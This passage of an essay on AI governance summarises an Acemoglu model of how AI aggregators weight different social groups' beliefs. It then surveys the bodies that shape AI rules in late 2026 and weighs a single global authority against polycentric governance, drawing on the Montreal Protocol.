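Everyone in their model starts with one equally good piece of first-hand evidence about an unknown number, so the best estimate is a simple average. People then repeatedly revise their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. Because they listen more to their own group, a majority's evidence ends up counting for more than its share. Suppose two-thirds of people belong to the majority, and everyone is five times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given outsider. The majority's evidence should get 67 per cent of the weight in the final consensus, but it gets 76 per cent.

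An AI aggregator could correct this. In each round it takes an average of current beliefs, giving each group a chosen "training weight", and updates its output:

next output = ρ × last output + (1 − ρ) × average of current beliefs

People mix this output into their own beliefs. If ρ is close to 0, the aggregator updates fast and mostly follows what people believe now, which already reflects the aggregator's earlier answers and people's habit of listening to their own group. If ρ is close to 1, it updates slowly and retains more of what it learned from the first-hand evidence, before people had influenced one another.

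No developer knows exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that bring the consensus closer to the best estimate across a wide range of conditions. They prove that a range of weights will do this if the aggregator updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially none will if it updates faster.

The next table applies their formula to the example above. It shows how much training weight a developer could put on the majority and still do better than having no AI. "Heavy" reliance means people give the AI 90 per cent of the weight when they revise their beliefs, and "light" means 1 per cent.

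| Updating | Minority relies heavily, majority lightly | Majority relies heavily, minority lightly | Weights that work in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 19% to 50% | 60% to 85% | None |
| Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 45% to 70% | 58% to 78% | 58% to 70% |

With fast updating, a developer who misjudges which group relies on AI can leave everyone worse informed than before. Favouring the minority is also risky. In a version of the model where both groups rely on AI equally and only modestly, giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is very low or very high.

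Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one global aggregator with several local ones. Each group now has first-hand evidence on only one of two topics. Hospital staff might know about a town's health, and factory workers about its jobs. A local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than outsiders do. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics, even when they update fast. A global aggregator that uses the same training weights for both topics does worse on at least one, because weights that improve learning about health worsen learning about jobs.

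The result supports keeping specialist journals, local reference works and separate language editions of Wikipedia, even if one AI system could summarise them all. Korean Wikipedia's translation tool is a small example of how a shared source can displace local judgement, because it imported English editors' views on what deserved an article.

However, the model's assumptions favour slow and local aggregators. The true number never changes in the model, so slow updating does no harm, but a real AI system that waited a year to learn about a new disease would be dangerous. People with no evidence on a topic start with an estimate of zero, and listening to them pulls the consensus away from the truth. Several companies now compete, but the model has only one global aggregator, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition to later research. If those companies train on largely the same text, they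 may add less variety than one would expect from their number.

### Who makes decisions about AI in late 2026

Many bodies already make rules that affect AI delegation. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Decision centre | Example | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer communities | curl handles reports of minor flaws in public | How many agents outsiders send |
| Professions and courts | The High Court in London warned lawyers who cite invented cases | Whether firms hire trainees |
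| Platforms and network companies | Cloudflare lets websites charge crawlers | Bots that successfully disguise themselves |
| Standards bodies | The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on signals for AI use of web content | Whether anyone obeys them |
| AI companies | Anthropic scans curl's code with the maintainers' consent | What rivals' agents do |
| States and the European Union | EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy | Much of what happens outside their markets |
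| International initiatives | Countries and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Anyone who did not sign |

Some of these centres do adjust to one another. EU copyright law lets publishers reserve their rights over text and data mining, and the EU's AI Act requires model developers to respect those reservations. A voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 links this law to robots.txt, an older technical convention, by having signatories promise that their training crawlers will obey it. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a formal specification of robots.txt in 2022 and set up a group in 2025 to design more precise signals. A publisher's robots.txt file can therefore carry some legal weight, although no single body planned the arrangement. The arrangement applies less clearly to an agent that fetches one page for one user.

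The international layer is newer and weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. His office said Britain will pursue the compact while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

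This system only partly meets Vincent Ostrom's three conditions. The bodies that govern the web come closest, since websites, network companies, standards bodies and courts each cover part of the problem and respond to one another. Cooperation also exists, though mostly between willing partners. The system is weakest at settling disputes. If agents from five companies overwhelm a volunteer project, its maintainers can complain publicly, block whatever they can identify, or sue, but they have no equivalent of Valencia's Thursday court that could quickly rule against all five.

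Expertise and trust are less well governed, because no institution is responsible for the supply of experts in fields such as software, or for trust in strangers. Governance of these resources is better described as fragmented than polycentric.

Speed makes mutual adjustment harder, because each centre has to react to the others as well as to AI. It could help if slow bodies set general rules that seldom need to change and local systems applied them in seconds. For example, a law might require every commercial agent to carry a traceable identity, while each website sets its own limits and adjusts them by the minute. The legislature would not have to know how busy any server is, but it would have to act early, because a website cannot apply graduated penalties to agents it cannot identify.

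### The case for one binding authority

Some dangers may be too serious to leave to such a patchwork. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (2021) argues for a body with binding authority over states in certain essential environmental matters, including a parliament-like role. Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues also call for collective global solutions to protect the systems that regulate the Earth in *Planetary commons*. Neither proposal concerns AI, but the same reasoning applies to any danger that one country can release on all the others.

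Some dangers, such as an AI model that helps its users make a highly contagious virus, could harm every country if just one fails to prevent them. Three agencies that all inspect the same product make a mistake less likely to get through, but adding countries that each supervise only their own developers makes one more likely. If each of twenty countries has a 99 per cent chance of preventing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 18 per cent. Developers may also move to the most lenient country, and each government may fear that strict rules will only help its rivals. Polycentric governance also loses one of its main attractions, trial and error, if the first error is irreversible.

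Most of the damage from delegation is easier to contain or repair. A country that keeps training doctors will still have them if its neighbour stops, although some may emigrate. Overloaded servers recover. Scam calls and floods of automated reports do cross borders, so one lenient country can cause trouble everywhere, but the harm builds gradually and people can try different remedies.

Defenders of polycentric governance also doubt that one authority could govern AI globally. Issues in Science and Technology's *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies* quotes the law and ethics scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who argue that emerging technologies involve too many applications, risks and interests for any single body to govern fully. The political scientist Oran Young, in an essay summarised by Berge and van Laerhoven, lists ways in which public authorities fail to protect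 the resources they manage: they reach deadlock, give in to well-organised interests, and defend old policies long after conditions have changed. AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby a world regulator, and if it made a bad decision, people could not compare the results with those of another jurisdiction.

This is a strong argument against Gargantua but a weaker one against a narrow rule that binds everyone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that such a rule can exist without Gargantua. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and almost all production of the chemicals it first targeted has ended. Its limits are binding, but national governments enforce them, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave reluctant countries a reason to join. A similar treaty could ban a few especially dangerous uses of AI and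 leave crawlers, training and job applications to smaller bodies.

An AI treaty would start with one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, because only a few companies can build the most capable models, just as a few chemical firms made most of the ozone-depleting gases. It would be harder to enforce later, because inspectors can count the tanks of refrigerant that leave a factory, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them without the originals going missing.
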